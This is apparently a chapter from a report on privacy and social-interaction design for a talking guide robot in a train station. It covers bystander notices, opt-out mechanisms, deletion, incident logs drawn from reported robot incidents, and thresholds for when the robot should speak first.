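| Form of notice | When Ana gets it | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign at the entrance | Before the robot can hear her | People in a hurry, people who can't see it or can't read its languages |
| Line or circle on the floor | At the edge of the area where the robot listens | People in a crowd, and blind travellers unless the line is raised |
| Light or screen on the robot | When the robot comes into view, perhaps already in range | Anyone behind the robot, far away or looking at a phone |
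| Spoken announcement | Whenever it plays | Deaf travellers, and anyone who passes between announcements |
| Conversation with the robot | After she has gone up to it and spoken | Everyone who doesn't ask |

A sign at the entrance gives Ana time to finish her story outside or take another route. It has to be short enough to read while walking, for example: "Talking robot by the stairs. It deletes what it overhears within five seconds. To avoid it, keep left of the yellow line." A phone number can go underneath, and the other information the GDPR requires can go on a leaflet or web page. For the sign to be accurate, the company that hosts the language model must also delete what the robot overhears within five seconds.

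Most of the evidence on recording lights comes from camera glasses, which also film strangers who haven't agreed to it. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) describes Snapchat's Spectacles, which had a ring of lights that came on during recording. One wearer said that people in most of his clips were asking what the light was, so they had noticed it but didn't know what it meant.

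Many people still find recording lights inadequate, even as smart glasses become more familiar. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought a recording light was sufficient. About four in ten bystanders said the lights were too small, and similar shares said that they were hard to see in bright surroundings, meant nothing to people who didn't know the device, or could be covered on purpose. Most participants had a university degree and all had just seen an explanation of the lights, so ordinary passers-by may understand them less well. A diary study of 15 wearers, summarised in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), found that distance and crowds also made the lights less effective, and that wearers often had to explain the device themselves.

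Unlike a pair of glasses, a robot has room for a large light on every side and a screen that shows words. But a guide robot's microphones are normally on all day, so a light that only means "microphone on" would never go out, and travellers would soon ignore it. The display should distinguish between sound that the robot is about to overwrite and sound that it is saving or sending to a server. Words such as "Saving this conversation" would be easier to understand than a colour code.

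People also have to believe the display. In focus groups for *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), participants pointed out that a light requires trust in the company that made it. An engineer can reduce the need for trust by wiring the light to the circuit that powers the microphone or transmitter, so that software can't switch on either device without the light. This protects against faults and hackers, but a passer-by can't see the wiring, so an outside inspector would have to check it.

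The robot's body can also give people the wrong impression. Windl and colleagues cite interviews in which people assumed that a humanoid robot's camera worked like human eyes and couldn't see behind the robot. *A qualitative observational video based study on perceived privacy* found that people had trouble judging the privacy of TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, while a cute robot such as the toy dinosaur PLEO might gain more trust and more data. An operator who chooses a friendly-looking robot should therefore make the notice more prominent.

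Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, and 71.7% of the bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted sound alerts in addition to lights. In the same researchers' interviews, though, a glasses user said a loud voice during photography was awkward. In the station, an announcement every two minutes would play 480 times in a 16-hour day, and a kiosk worker would hear it 240 times in a shift. A short sound when the robot starts saving a conversation would be a better compromise. It would play about 100 times a day and warn companions standing beside the user, though deaf companions would still need the screen. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) also argues for combining signals, since people can miss a light because they are distracted or because they can't see it.

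### Asking the robot about privacy

A robot that talks can also answer questions about itself. Grasso, Willamowski and Park (2024), of the research laboratory Naver Labs Europe, studied conversations about privacy between people and an office robot, including what people asked. They found the approach promising with both the physical robot and a virtual agent, but the conversational software of the time limited the results, and people sometimes preferred to talk to a human.

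Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the robot would probably understand the questions better now. However, a model may give a plausible but false answer about how long the operator keeps recordings. The software should therefore take facts about storage and suppliers from a text the operator has approved, and refer anything else to a person.

A bystander like Ana has to walk up to the microphones and speak to learn whether they are recording her, and she may not trust the robot's answer. An office worker who meets the same robot every day has time and a reason to ask. In the station, conversations with the robot about privacy are useful mainly for the 100 users and their companions, so someone at the information desk should also be able to answer the same questions.

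More information doesn't necessarily lead people to protect themselves. In *Effects of privacy warning on the intention to disclose personal information*, Aryania, Huertas-Garcia and colleagues had more than 100 people talk with a robot, which gave some of them privacy warnings during the conversation. People accepted the robot more when it gave warnings, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they disclosed overall. Those who got warnings disclosed more of the less sensitive information. A study of this size could miss a modest effect. In the team's earlier experiment, only 6.2% of participants had intended to share personal information, but 98% did.

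Warnings may increase acceptance because people read privacy notices as more protective than they are, an explanation Aryania and colleagues take from earlier research on consumers. An operator could then gain goodwill from a notice without recording any less, so higher acceptance after a warning is weak evidence that the warning has protected anyone.

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, found that a chance to refuse mattered more to people than an explanation. They showed 200 people videos of a robot that reported on a client's activities to a human coach. Viewers rated the robot as more trustworthy and its handling of data as more appropriate when it first asked the client what it could share, even though the client then allowed everything. Explaining the data in more detail had no significant effect. The researchers tested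 only four of the eight possible combinations of features, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of control from the combined effect of the others, and the person in the videos was a client rather than a bystander. But Wang and colleagues interviewed a glasses user who made a similar point about notices: "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

### Ways to refuse

The most obvious way for Ana to refuse is to hold up a palm or say "don't record me". Neither needs equipment, and a robot should respond to both, although it has to be watching or listening to notice them. A traveller holding a suitcase and a child can't easily gesture, and a raised palm may also be a greeting.

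Wang and colleagues discussed 12 privacy mechanisms with ten researchers or designers and ten glasses users. Gesture recognition did especially badly for public places, where none of the users chose it. One said it meant "transferring the burden to the victim". A spontaneous gesture is still worth honouring, but it can't be the main protection for 4,900 people.

Bystanders could instead carry a device that signals their refusal. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a system called BystandARIA, in which a bystander's flashing LED signals to the camera software whether to blur faces. The system detected the signal 85% of the time in controlled tests and was sensitive to light, distance and movement. If 200 people a day wore such a device in the station and it worked as well there, the robot would miss 30 of them. The device also wouldn't help anyone who didn't know to bring one.

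Limiting recording by zone requires less effort from people. In Wang and colleagues' interviews, software that automatically disables recording in sensitive places got the highest privacy ratings, 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users. Satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another, which is a problem for glasses, but a station robot can use a map of the hall. It could switch off its microphones and cameras near the toilets, the first-aid room and the benches where people wait together. When parked elsewhere, it could listen only to people inside a marked circle. Its microphones would also pick up voices from outside the circle, so the robot would have to use the direction and loudness of each voice to reject them, and the operator would have to test how often this fails.

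The circle shifts the burden to the 100 people who want help, who step into it while everyone else walks past. If the robot still needs its laser scanner outside the circle to avoid hitting people, the sign should say there is no listening or filming in the rest of the hall, because "no sensing" would be false.

Physically blocking or disconnecting a microphone is the clearest way to show that it is off. Research on "tangible privacy" studies controls that people can see or touch, such as a camera shutter, partly because people with little technical knowledge can understand them. Windl and colleagues collected 86 ways for a home robot to show that a sensor or its internet connection is off, and asked 1,720 people to rate one each. Eight of the ten highest-rated ways physically prevented the sensor or connection from working, for example by covering the camera, detaching the microphone or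 removing its cable. A robot covering its ears with its hands or facing the wall was rated near the bottom.

The exact ranking isn't reliable, because only 20 people rated each method and they disagreed widely. An average on the 100-point privacy scale could easily be off by 15 points. The participants also read descriptions of robots in their own homes. Still, the result fits the focus groups, where people said they trusted a physical barrier even if they didn't trust the company. In a station, the barrier would need to cover every microphone, since a passer-by who sees one cap can't tell whether there is a second microphone behind it.

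An operator also has to decide who may turn off the microphones. If 1% of bystanders each pressed a button that turned them off for a minute, the robot would be unable to hear for 49 minutes a day, about 5% of its working time. This is tolerable, but Ana would have to approach the robot to press the button. Keeping the microphones off until someone presses a button to start them avoids this, as long as staff can help people who can't use the button.

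Finally, Ana can take another route, which works even if every sensor and indicator fails. In the six situations that Wang and colleagues described, between 52% and 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera. The detour must be free of steps, about as quick as the main route, and signposted before the routes split. The easiest way to provide one is to put the robot at the side of the hall, away from the stairs and exits.

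### How to remember a refusal

Suppose Ana asks a robot on Monday not to keep data about her, then comes back on Thursday. The robot can honour her request only if it recognises her, which would require keeping data about her.

If 200 regular travellers opted out and the operator stored a template of each face, the robot would have to scan all 5,000 people a day, including 4,800 who had made no request. If it failed to recognise 5% of the 200, it would still record ten people who had opted out. The legal objections to such scanning are serious, and a leak would expose a list of people who care about their privacy. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that a similar scheme, in which people register their faces so that online platforms can warn them about uploaded images, meant building "an extremely dangerous dataset".

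A badge would let people refuse recording without face recognition, but a badge with its own number would let the operator track its owner. The station could instead give out badges that all transmit the same signal. The robot could then detect that somebody nearby objected, without identifying them, and stop saving sound until that person had gone. Someone who carries the only badge in the hall every morning might still be recognisable from the pattern, and people would have to collect and carry the badges.

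The robot needs very little memory to honor a refusal for a single encounter. It can follow Ana as a moving shape, apply her refusal to that shape, and delete the track when she leaves. She has to refuse again each time she comes back, which could mean 440 refusals a year for a commuter who passes twice a day.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue in *Human-Robot Interaction Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls to Dynamic Learning* that robots should learn each person's privacy norms through interaction. This might suit a home or a small office, where the robot already knows a few people and they can correct it. In a station it would make the paradox worse, because the robot would need a profile of each passer-by to know what they wanted kept private.

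An operator can respect refusals without keeping a list of faces by treating everyone as having refused until they choose to use the robot. If the robot saves nothing about bystanders, it doesn't need to store their recording preferences. It also shouldn't single out bystanders by default, because some people object to being greeted. With these defaults, the operator loses some data and some chances to offer help.

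### Complaints and deletion

Before a traveller can complain about a robot, she has to identify it. Robots of the same model look alike, so each should carry a large number on its front and back, as a bus does, with the operator's name and telephone number. A QR code can help, but it shouldn't be the only way to make contact, because people without smartphones can't use it and everyone else has to stand close to the robot to scan it. The robot should also give its number when asked.

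Someone with the authority to stop the robot should be there to answer the telephone whenever it is working. Station staff should be able to take complaints too, since most travellers will go to whoever is wearing a uniform. Nobody should have to create an account or give a name to report that a robot blocked the lift.

A robot that draws few complaints may still be causing problems. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 31% to 39% of bystanders said they would ask for their data to be deleted, depending on the situation, but at most 13% said they would complain formally to an authority. Respondents were predicting how they would act in imagined encounters, and the real figures may be much lower, since nobody asked for deletion in the 2019 mall experiment.

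Deletion is difficult when the operator doesn't know who the speakers are. If Ana asks the operator to remove her remark, staff could search the transcripts for a woman with a hospital appointment. But she would have to reveal the secret again to help them, and they would read other people's conversations while searching. Asking for her photograph or a voice sample would give the operator more data about her than it had before.

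Deleting by time and place is simpler. If Ana says she passed robot 3 at about 8:40 on Monday, the operator can delete everything the robot picked up from bystanders between 8:30 and 8:50, and have its suppliers do the same, without knowing who she is. A request for a copy of the recording needs stricter checks, because giving it to the wrong person would expose somebody else's conversation, while deleting a stranger's words by mistake usually does little harm. The operator should not delete a recording that may be evidence, since the person asking could be the one it incriminates. It should store that recording separately and let very few people access it until the complaint is settled.

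### Who controlled the robot

A complaint may also require police to find and seize the robot, as a case in Cologne shows. Police said they were called on the night of 10 to 11 October 2026 because a humanoid robot had touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her. According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), officers found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it, along with the phones of its suspected owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion. Police described both as suspects but had not charged them. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us".

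Investigators were examining whether somebody had programmed the robot's movements in advance or controlled them live. *Ermittlungen in Köln* reported that police were also reviewing videos, including their own footage. On 14 October, CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) reported that police were still trying to determine whether the two had deliberately controlled the robot's actions. No reports of charges or findings had followed by early December.

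The lawyers and ethicists in Euronews' *Kölner Roboter-Fall* (2026) agree that the machine is not to blame. Which person is to blame depends on how the robot was controlled. If someone was controlling it live, it is probably that person. If it was running a programmed sequence, one person may have written the sequence and another started it. If software chose the movement, investigators would have to look at who deployed the robot and what they knew about its behaviour. A witness can't tell by watching how the robot was controlled, so the girl's complaint shouldn't depend on her knowing that.

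In Cologne, police had the robot and two phones within hours. A station operator can't count on that, especially if the person at the controls is in another city, so its robot should keep an incident log with:

- the robot's number, position and software version, with the exact time
- whether it was acting on its own, running a programmed sequence or under live control, and which account gave the commands
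- the movements it carried out and the words it spoke
- any use of the stop button, and any change of operator or settings
- complaints and staff reports, with what the operator did about them and when

Most of this log concerns the machine and the people running it, so the operator can keep it for months while still deleting overheard speech within seconds. The exception is the robot's own words, which may repeat something a traveller told it, so fewer people should have access to them. Everyone who can control the robot needs an individual account, because a shared password would make the log nearly useless. The operator could also regularly send the station owner a copy, so that nobody could quietly rewrite the log after a complaint.

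A log of this kind sometimes won't show enough to settle what happened. For example, it might show that an arm moved at 23:14 but not whom it touched. Saving all the video would help, but it would mean keeping footage of thousands of people a day in case one of them needed the evidence. A reasonable compromise is a button that lets staff, or a person who has been hurt, save the short video buffer before the robot overwrites it.

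Privately owned robots are harder to trace, because a station's rules don't apply to a teenager who takes one out at night. Wang and colleagues' interviewees discussed marking every recording with the identity of the device that made it, which would require owners to register under their real names. One glasses user said he probably wouldn't buy a device with that feature. His reluctance is reasonable for glasses worn all day, but the public has a stronger claim to know who owns a robot that can grab or knock over a stranger. A control log kept on the robot, which police could open only with legal authority, would protect the owner better than constant reports to the manufacturer.

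## When to approach, speak and withdraw

Complaint lines and control logs deal with bad encounters after the fact. Careful rules for whom the robot approaches, when it speaks and how it leaves will reduce the number that go wrong. The station operator could begin with the procedure below. Its distances and times are starting values to adjust on site, because no study has established the best ones for a talking robot in a station.

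1. Detect. The robot follows people as anonymous moving shapes from about six metres away and looks for anyone who slows down, faces it or changes course towards it.
2. Wait. It stays where it is and keeps quiet for two seconds, because many people glance at a robot and walk on.
3. Offer. It turns its screen towards the person and shows a word such as "Directions?" It speaks only if the person speaks first or clearly stays to be helped.
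4. Talk. It answers in a sentence or two and lets the person interrupt.
5. Check. It pauses for three seconds. If the person is still facing it, it asks once whether they need anything else.
6. Leave. It stops talking, turns its screen away and gives the person room.

If someone refuses at any point, the robot goes straight to the last step.

Research systems often cover only part of the decision about when to approach, speak and withdraw. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026) describes a robot that estimates whether a person is willing to talk, then approaches or keeps out of the way. The system in *When to Say "Hi"* (2025) chooses between greeting a person, letting the person greet it, and waiting. But it starts only after someone has agreed to the data processing and walked up to the robot, when most of the difficulty for bystanders is over.

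### Signs of willingness and refusal

People mostly turn a robot down without saying anything. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, filmed these refusals in a university café, where a hidden researcher steered a rubbish bin on wheels towards customers at lunchtime on five days. The researcher deliberately sent it towards people who were busy, sometimes from behind or in the middle of a conversation. Flyers told customers that they consented by coming in, which is a doubtful form of agreement. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with somebody throwing something away and 64 with no interest in the robot.

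An encounter usually began when someone's gaze shifted, most often with the robot about 1.2 metres away. The person's next action was more informative. A wave could be a request for service, and a change of posture could be a refusal. Someone who looked away might be ignoring the robot on purpose, while someone who carried on might not have noticed it. Two experienced observers agreed well on when the robot had enough information to decide (0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show that they had read people's wishes correctly.

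At 1.2 metres, a robot moving at walking speed is about a second from contact, so it can't wait for a glance before slowing down. When Bu and colleagues' software is unsure, it keeps "probing", continuing as before while it gathers more evidence. That suits a study designed to provoke reactions, but a station robot should stay where it is and not speak when it is unsure.

A person's path is also an incomplete guide to whether they will talk to a robot. ATR's *Trajectories of people approaching the robot to interact*, a collection of recordings from a shopping mall, includes people who walked towards the robot and others who changed course to reach it. A few were heading elsewhere and began talking only after the robot approached them, so a robot that always waited would not have spoken with them.

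| Sign | Usual reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps looking at the robot | Interest | A blind traveller can't do this, some autistic people avoid eye contact, and a frightened person may stare |
| Slows down or stops | May want help | The person may have a heavy bag, a sore hip or a new message |
| Turns towards the robot | Interest | The departure board may be behind it |
| Gives short answers | Wants to finish | The person may stammer, or know little of the language |
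| Steps back | The robot is too close | A deaf traveller may be trying to see the whole screen |
| Doesn't respond | Refusal | The person may not have heard or noticed |

Culture also changes these readings. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked nearly 9,000 people in 42 countries how close a stranger should stand. The national averages ran from under 80 centimetres in Argentina to over 130 in Romania, so the same step forward could seem normal to one traveller and pushy to another. Norms about eye contact differ too, and in many places a polite "maybe later" means no. The robot can use the larger distance for everyone and let people come closer if they want to. It shouldn't guess a traveller's nationality from her face to choose a distance.

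A robot that treats every unclear sign as a refusal protects people who want to be left alone, but it could leave out travellers whose disability makes their interest hard to detect. The operator can reduce this problem by letting these travellers start the encounter themselves, for example by pressing a raised button on a tactile path, calling a telephone number or asking at the information desk.

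Software can also try to predict discomfort from movement alone. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had volunteers meet a mobile robot one at a time and report how comfortable they felt. Comfort was moderately correlated with measures such as the smallest distance between person and robot and the projected time to a collision. The best predictor had an odds ratio of 3.67. If one in five people are uncomfortable when such a predictor gives no warning, just under half are uncomfortable when it gives one. A warning is therefore a good enough reason for the robot to slow down, but the predictor would still miss many people who are uncomfortable.

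### Experiments with approaching people

In the best-known early work, *How to Approach Humans?* (2010), Satake, Kanda and colleagues started with a robot that simply headed for people in a Japanese shopping mall and spoke to them. They studied why this so often failed. Some people walked away too fast for the robot to reach them. Some didn't notice it even when it spoke. Others seemed interested but weren't sure that it was addressing them, so they said nothing. The rest understood that the robot was addressing them and refused.

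The team then built a robot that predicts where people will walk, chooses someone who doesn't seem busy, comes from the front, and turns its body to show whom it is addressing. *A Robot that Approaches Pedestrians* (2012) reports that the simple method succeeded in 35.1% of approaches and the new one in 55.9%. Coming from the front is also plainly better than surprising someone. But the new robot still failed in 44% of approaches, even though it chose people who looked free, and someone who walks too fast for a robot to catch may already be refusing. A successful approach doesn't show that the person was glad of it, either.

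Robots can also follow the example of human staff. In *May I Help You?*, Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015) observed how mall employees approached visitors. Employees took a few steps toward visitors who were coming to ask something. When a visitor's intention was unclear, employees only showed that they were available, as the robot does with the silent offer in the procedure above.

*A Service Robot in the Wild* (Arreghini, Abbate and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of such an offer on 1,777 passers-by at a Swiss university. A small robot on a table by the wall held a box of chocolates. Every five minutes it switched between three behaviours: holding the open box out continuously, offering it to anyone within 1.5 metres, or offering it when software estimated a more than 85% chance that a person would interact. In the third, it withdrew the offer if the estimate fell below 75%.

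People reached for the box within six seconds after 35.9% of the offers triggered by distance and 44.9% of those triggered by the software. Reading people's behaviour therefore helped, but a stated probability of 85% was far too high as a forecast that somebody would take the offer promptly. An operator who uses such a number in a decision rule has to check it against what people do.

Active offers may also have made people more willing to accept. About 19% of passers-by reached for a chocolate when the robot actively offered one, compared with 15% when it just held out the box. The passive group had only 351 people, so this difference could be due to chance. Free chocolate is also easier to accept than a conversation with a machine.

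The newest results are less encouraging about moving a detector to a new site. In *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict, about a second ahead, who would touch a robot. They trained it on recordings from one robot and tested it on recordings from another robot at a different site. In the test recordings from public squares in New York, 3.0% of the people tracked touched the robot.

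Facing the robot was a useful sign at both sites, but head tilt predicted opposite outcomes at the two, perhaps because the cameras were at different heights. In New York, a crude rule based on how large a person appeared in the image ranked people better than any of the trained models. It correctly flagged 61% of those who touched the robot and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the others. The team's neural networks that used people's position and size missed at least 83% of the people who touched the robot at either site, because the cut-off chosen at the old site was far too strict for the new one.

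Touching a rubbish bin is not the same as wanting to talk. The test also used selected moments, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate of a robot that watches a hall all day. Resetting the cut-off on site should help, but a supplier's accuracy figure from another building is not enough to justify letting a robot speak first.

### When speaking first is worth it

Suppose that speaking first to someone who wants contact brings a benefit B, and that speaking to someone who doesn't has a cost C. Keeping quiet counts as zero. If p is the probability that the person wants contact, the expected value of speaking is

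pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

If an unwanted approach is four times as bad as a welcome one is good, the robot should speak first only when it is at least 80% sure the person will welcome it. At 80%, the expected benefit equals the expected harm (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4).

In the station, 100 of the 5,000 people passing each day want help. Even with a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else, the robot would make 90 right approaches and 245 wrong ones (5% of 4,900). The probability that a flagged person wants help is 90/335, or about 0.27. With the chosen values, the day's approaches would bring 90 units of benefit and 980 units of harm.

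To reach 0.8 with 90 right approaches, the robot can make at most 22 wrong ones. The rate of wrong flags among the other 4,900 people therefore has to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Until the operator has shown on site that the detector can do this, the robot should wait for people to address it.

| Case | Right approaches | Wrong approaches | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall, 5% wrongly flagged | 90 | 245 | 0.27 |
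| Whole hall, 0.4% wrongly flagged | 90 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Whole hall, with the error rates of the size rule in New York | 61 | 652 | 0.09 |
| Only the departure board, where 100 of 500 people want help, 5% wrongly flagged | 90 | 20 | 0.82 |

The last row assumes that everyone who wants help stops at the board. This is an oversimplification, but it shows that putting the robot in a better position can achieve as much as using a detector with less than a tenth of the errors. An operator will usually find it easier to move the robot than to improve the detector.

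Setting C at 4 is a judgement, and an operator might think it too high. With C = 1 the threshold drops to 0.5, but the 5% detector still falls well short of it. Its approaches would do more good than harm only if an unwanted one were about a third as bad as a welcome one is good. The harm may also rise with repetition. A commuter who passes the robot 440 times a year would get about 22 unwanted approaches if the errors fell at random, and more if something about her walk regularly set off the detector.

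B is easy to overestimate, because it should include only what a person gains from the robot speaking first. A traveller who was about to ask anyway gains a second or two. B may be large for a blind traveller who doesn't know the robot is there. If it is 10 and C stays at 4, the threshold drops to about 0.29. The robot would still need a good reason to think he wants help, since a white cane alone shows only that he may not see the sign. In an emergency, such as somebody walking towards a closed escalator shaft, the benefit is so great that the robot should speak even on slight evidence.

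The calculation also supports making a silent offer before speaking. Someone who doesn't want directions can ignore a word on a screen, so the cost might be only 0.25. With B = 1, the threshold is then 0.2, and even the 5% detector passes. Some people will miss the screen, which reduces the benefit, but the robot won't interrupt anyone.

A conversational agent can wait to be addressed and still be easy to find. *Designing Personalized and Situated Conversational AI in Urban Public Space* (Kim and Shim, 2026) describes Lee Sol, a digital character on giant screens at a commercial complex in Seoul. Passers-by start a conversation by scanning a code, then continue it on their own phones for up to five turns, and they can leave at any moment. The system therefore doesn't have to detect strangers or talk to a crowd through a loudspeaker, though it does exclude people without a smartphone. It also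 logs whom visitors came with, so even when people start the conversation, there is still the question of what data the operator may keep.

### The robot in the lane in Macau

A robot can frighten someone without speaking. At about nine in the evening on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was looking at her phone in the Patane district of Macau when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. Police told the news agency Lusa that it hadn't touched or injured her but that she felt ill and needed hospital treatment (*Macau*, 2026). The hospital later discharged her, and she didn't press charges.

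Reports differ on how the robot ended up behind the woman. Audacy's *Police detain humanoid robot after it frightens elderly woman* describes it as following close behind her, but also gives the owner's account that it had halted when she stopped and was waiting for her to move. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) adds that it couldn't get round her and stood there with its lights on. The short video that spread online shows the argument afterwards, so it can't establish what happened before she turned.

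The robot belonged to a tutoring centre, and police said that one of the centre's employees was operating it. He told them he was testing it before using it in promotions. According to Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*, the centre's head said the robot was in a hybrid mode that combined programmed movement with remote control, and that staff were supervising. No account suggests that a language model or any other software had picked the woman out to talk to. The public record doesn't show whether the employee or a program stopped the robot behind her.

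The robot's response made things worse. In CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026), the woman shouts "why bother me?" while the robot waves its metal arms at her. If the owner's account is right, the robot wasn't trying to engage her. But she couldn't know that, and a person who finds a machine standing close behind them at night will feel approached.

The robot needed to start withdrawing before she turned round. When she stopped, it should have stopped several metres back. If the lane was too narrow to pass her at a comfortable distance, it should have backed out or waited at the side until she moved on. The employee could also have walked ahead and told her that a robot was coming. Switching the lights off would have been a poor solution, because an unlit robot in the dark is even more surprising. A dim, steady light seen from far away gives people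 time to understand what they are seeing.

Once she was upset, the robot should have lowered its arms, kept silent and moved slowly away from her while the employee came forward to apologise and see whether she needed help. The employee would have needed a button that overrides any programmed gesture. The centre's head went with her to the hospital and brought her home, which is more than many operators might do, but this help came after she had been harmed.

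Two Macau lawmakers responded by calling for registration, liability insurance, advance notice and on-site supervision. Insurance and registration would help someone with a claim. Supervision alone is a less convincing remedy, since the centre says staff were already supervising. Staff need to be close enough to intervene, and they need instructions about when to do so. The centre had also run promotions for six months, including at tourist sites, and described the responses as positive. But the reactions of visitors who gather to film a robot at a famous ruin are poor evidence of how a resident would react to one in a lane at night.

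A robot can frighten people without approaching them. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a lifelike robot, originally meant to answer enquiries, after a visitor complained that it had scared them. 新京报's *江苏一医院仿真机器人被指太吓人，医院回应：已经撤下* (2026) reports that it was on display with its head drooping. A rule about approaching would not have helped, but a less human face or a better resting posture might have.

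### How to leave

The robot should begin to leave as soon as one of these things happens:

- the person says no, asks it to stop, or holds up a palm
- the person steps back, turns away or walks off
- the person looks frightened or raises their voice at it
- a silent offer gets no response within about three seconds
- the person has the answer and doesn't respond when the robot checks

One clear refusal is enough for the robot to withdraw. Short answers are weaker evidence, since "platform four?" and "yes" are normal in a station, but a short answer combined with a glance towards the exit should count as a refusal. If the robot mistakes a pause for a refusal, the person can speak to it again.

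The robot should stop speaking within about half a second, even in the middle of a word. The software has to clear any sentences waiting in the speech synthesiser, or the robot will keep talking after it should have stopped. The robot can say a closing phrase such as "Have a good trip" to a satisfied user or "All right" to someone who has refused, but it should say nothing to someone who has already turned away. The closing phrase must not contain a question, an apology that needs an answer, or a reminder of what else the robot can do.

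The robot then needs to make room. A humanoid can fall as well as reach, so the gap should be larger than its height plus a margin, or about two metres for a machine like the 127-centimetre Unitree G1. RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026) reports that a humanoid in China hit a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth, and that compensation still hadn't been agreed nine months later. If there are people behind the robot, it should stand still with its arms down until it can move safely, rather than risk backing into them.

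After leaving someone, the robot should not approach her again while she is in the hall. To avoid her, it can use the same temporary track of her movements that it would use if she had refused to be recorded. If she returns with a question, it should answer normally. If it loses track of her in a crowd, it should stop making offers nearby for a few minutes, because it can no longer tell who refused.

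A crowd can also prevent a robot from leaving. Sugiura, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Controllability of Interaction Between Pedestrian and Autonomous Mobile Robot*, point out that a robot that only avoids people may stop altogether when every path looks unsafe. They propose that robots also use their own movements to guide pedestrians. This could clear a jam, but passers-by would have to give way more. A station robot with no urgent errand should wait by a wall for the train crowd to pass. If it is blocking a door or a ramp, it can say "Excuse me, I need to move" once, then call staff.

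Someone who blocks a robot on purpose may be playing, protesting or trying to get its attention. The robot should stop and keep its arms still. It shouldn't argue, push through, sound an alarm or threaten to record the person. After about 20 seconds it can alert a staff member, who may be able to find out what the person wants.

A person who follows the robot might want help but be unsure how to ask, so the robot can stop and make one silent offer. If she ignores the offer and keeps following, the robot should go slowly to the staffed information desk and stay there, because speeding up could turn the encounter into a chase. If she had refused earlier, the robot should skip the offer and wait for her to speak. Groups of children need separate precautions.

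## What to do with overheard speech

A robot can keep its distance from Ana and say nothing to her, yet still hear every word she says to her brother about the scan and Dr Nowak. The operator can set the robot to avoid capturing her words, discard them before transcribing them, keep them out of the language model's memory, or at least not repeat them. Removing her words earlier means relying on fewer later safeguards, but early filters also lose some of what users say.

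### Listening to less of the hall

With push-to-talk, the microphones work only while someone holds down a button. In the station, users talk for about 50 minutes of a 16-hour day. If bystanders' speech were spread evenly over the day, the robot would pick up about four minutes of it instead of 82. The real figure would be higher, because users tend to come when the hall is busy. Push-to-talk also excludes people who can't use the button and cuts off the first words of anyone who speaks too soon. And the robot would still pick up Ana's speech if she talked beside her brother while he held the button.

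Directional listening needs no button. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mobile robot at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka with four microphone channels on its head. Its software listened only to a person within two metres and inside a 60-degree sector, and to nobody if no one was that close. The robot held conversations in a loud pavilion that about 7,300 people entered over six days. For privacy reasons, the team collected no data there, so the evidence is mostly the team's own observations.

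The system missed people who spoke quietly and people who turned to talk to a second robot. It listened to less sound, but to locate people it needed a camera two metres up that watched the whole area. The microphones still picked up sound from outside the sector, which the software ignored. An operator who uses this method has to make sure that the ignored sound is also deleted.

### Working out whom a remark is for

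Direction isn't enough when Ana is standing next to her brother. The robot then needs addressee detection, which can also use the speaker's gaze, tone and wording, and what happened just before. Tone helps because people tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to machines.

A robot has to transcribe a remark before it can use the wording. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a robot for group conversations that sends each utterance to Google's speech service before deciding whether to speak.

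Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, put the decision before transcription. Their program, made by the company Attention Labs, runs on a small processor without a graphics card. It reduces sound from other directions, then gives each utterance a score *c* between 0 and 1 for how much it sounds like speech to a device. A further component looks at the last eight seconds and produces a factor α, also between 0 and 1. The program passes the audio on only if

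α × c ≥ 0.70

Suppose "do it again" scores 0.8. Just after someone asks the robot a question, α might be 0.95. Multiplying the two gives 0.76, and the robot sends the audio off the device. In the middle of a family conversation, α might be 0.3, which gives 0.24, and the audio stays on the device.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices, with one to four people present. Using sound alone, the program had a precision of 89% (the share of accepted speech that was meant for the device) and a recall of 83% (the share of speech meant for the device that it accepted). Adding a camera raised precision to 97% and recall to 93%. With four people present, the camera version's precision fell to 94% and its recall to 88%.

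These are a company's internal results on its own data, and one of them looks better than it should to a bystander. The sound-only version accepted 3.8% of speech meant for another person. Because the test contained much more of that speech than speech meant for the device, about a quarter of what it accepted was not meant for the device. The 89% figure is higher because it averages over recording sessions instead of individual stretches of speech.

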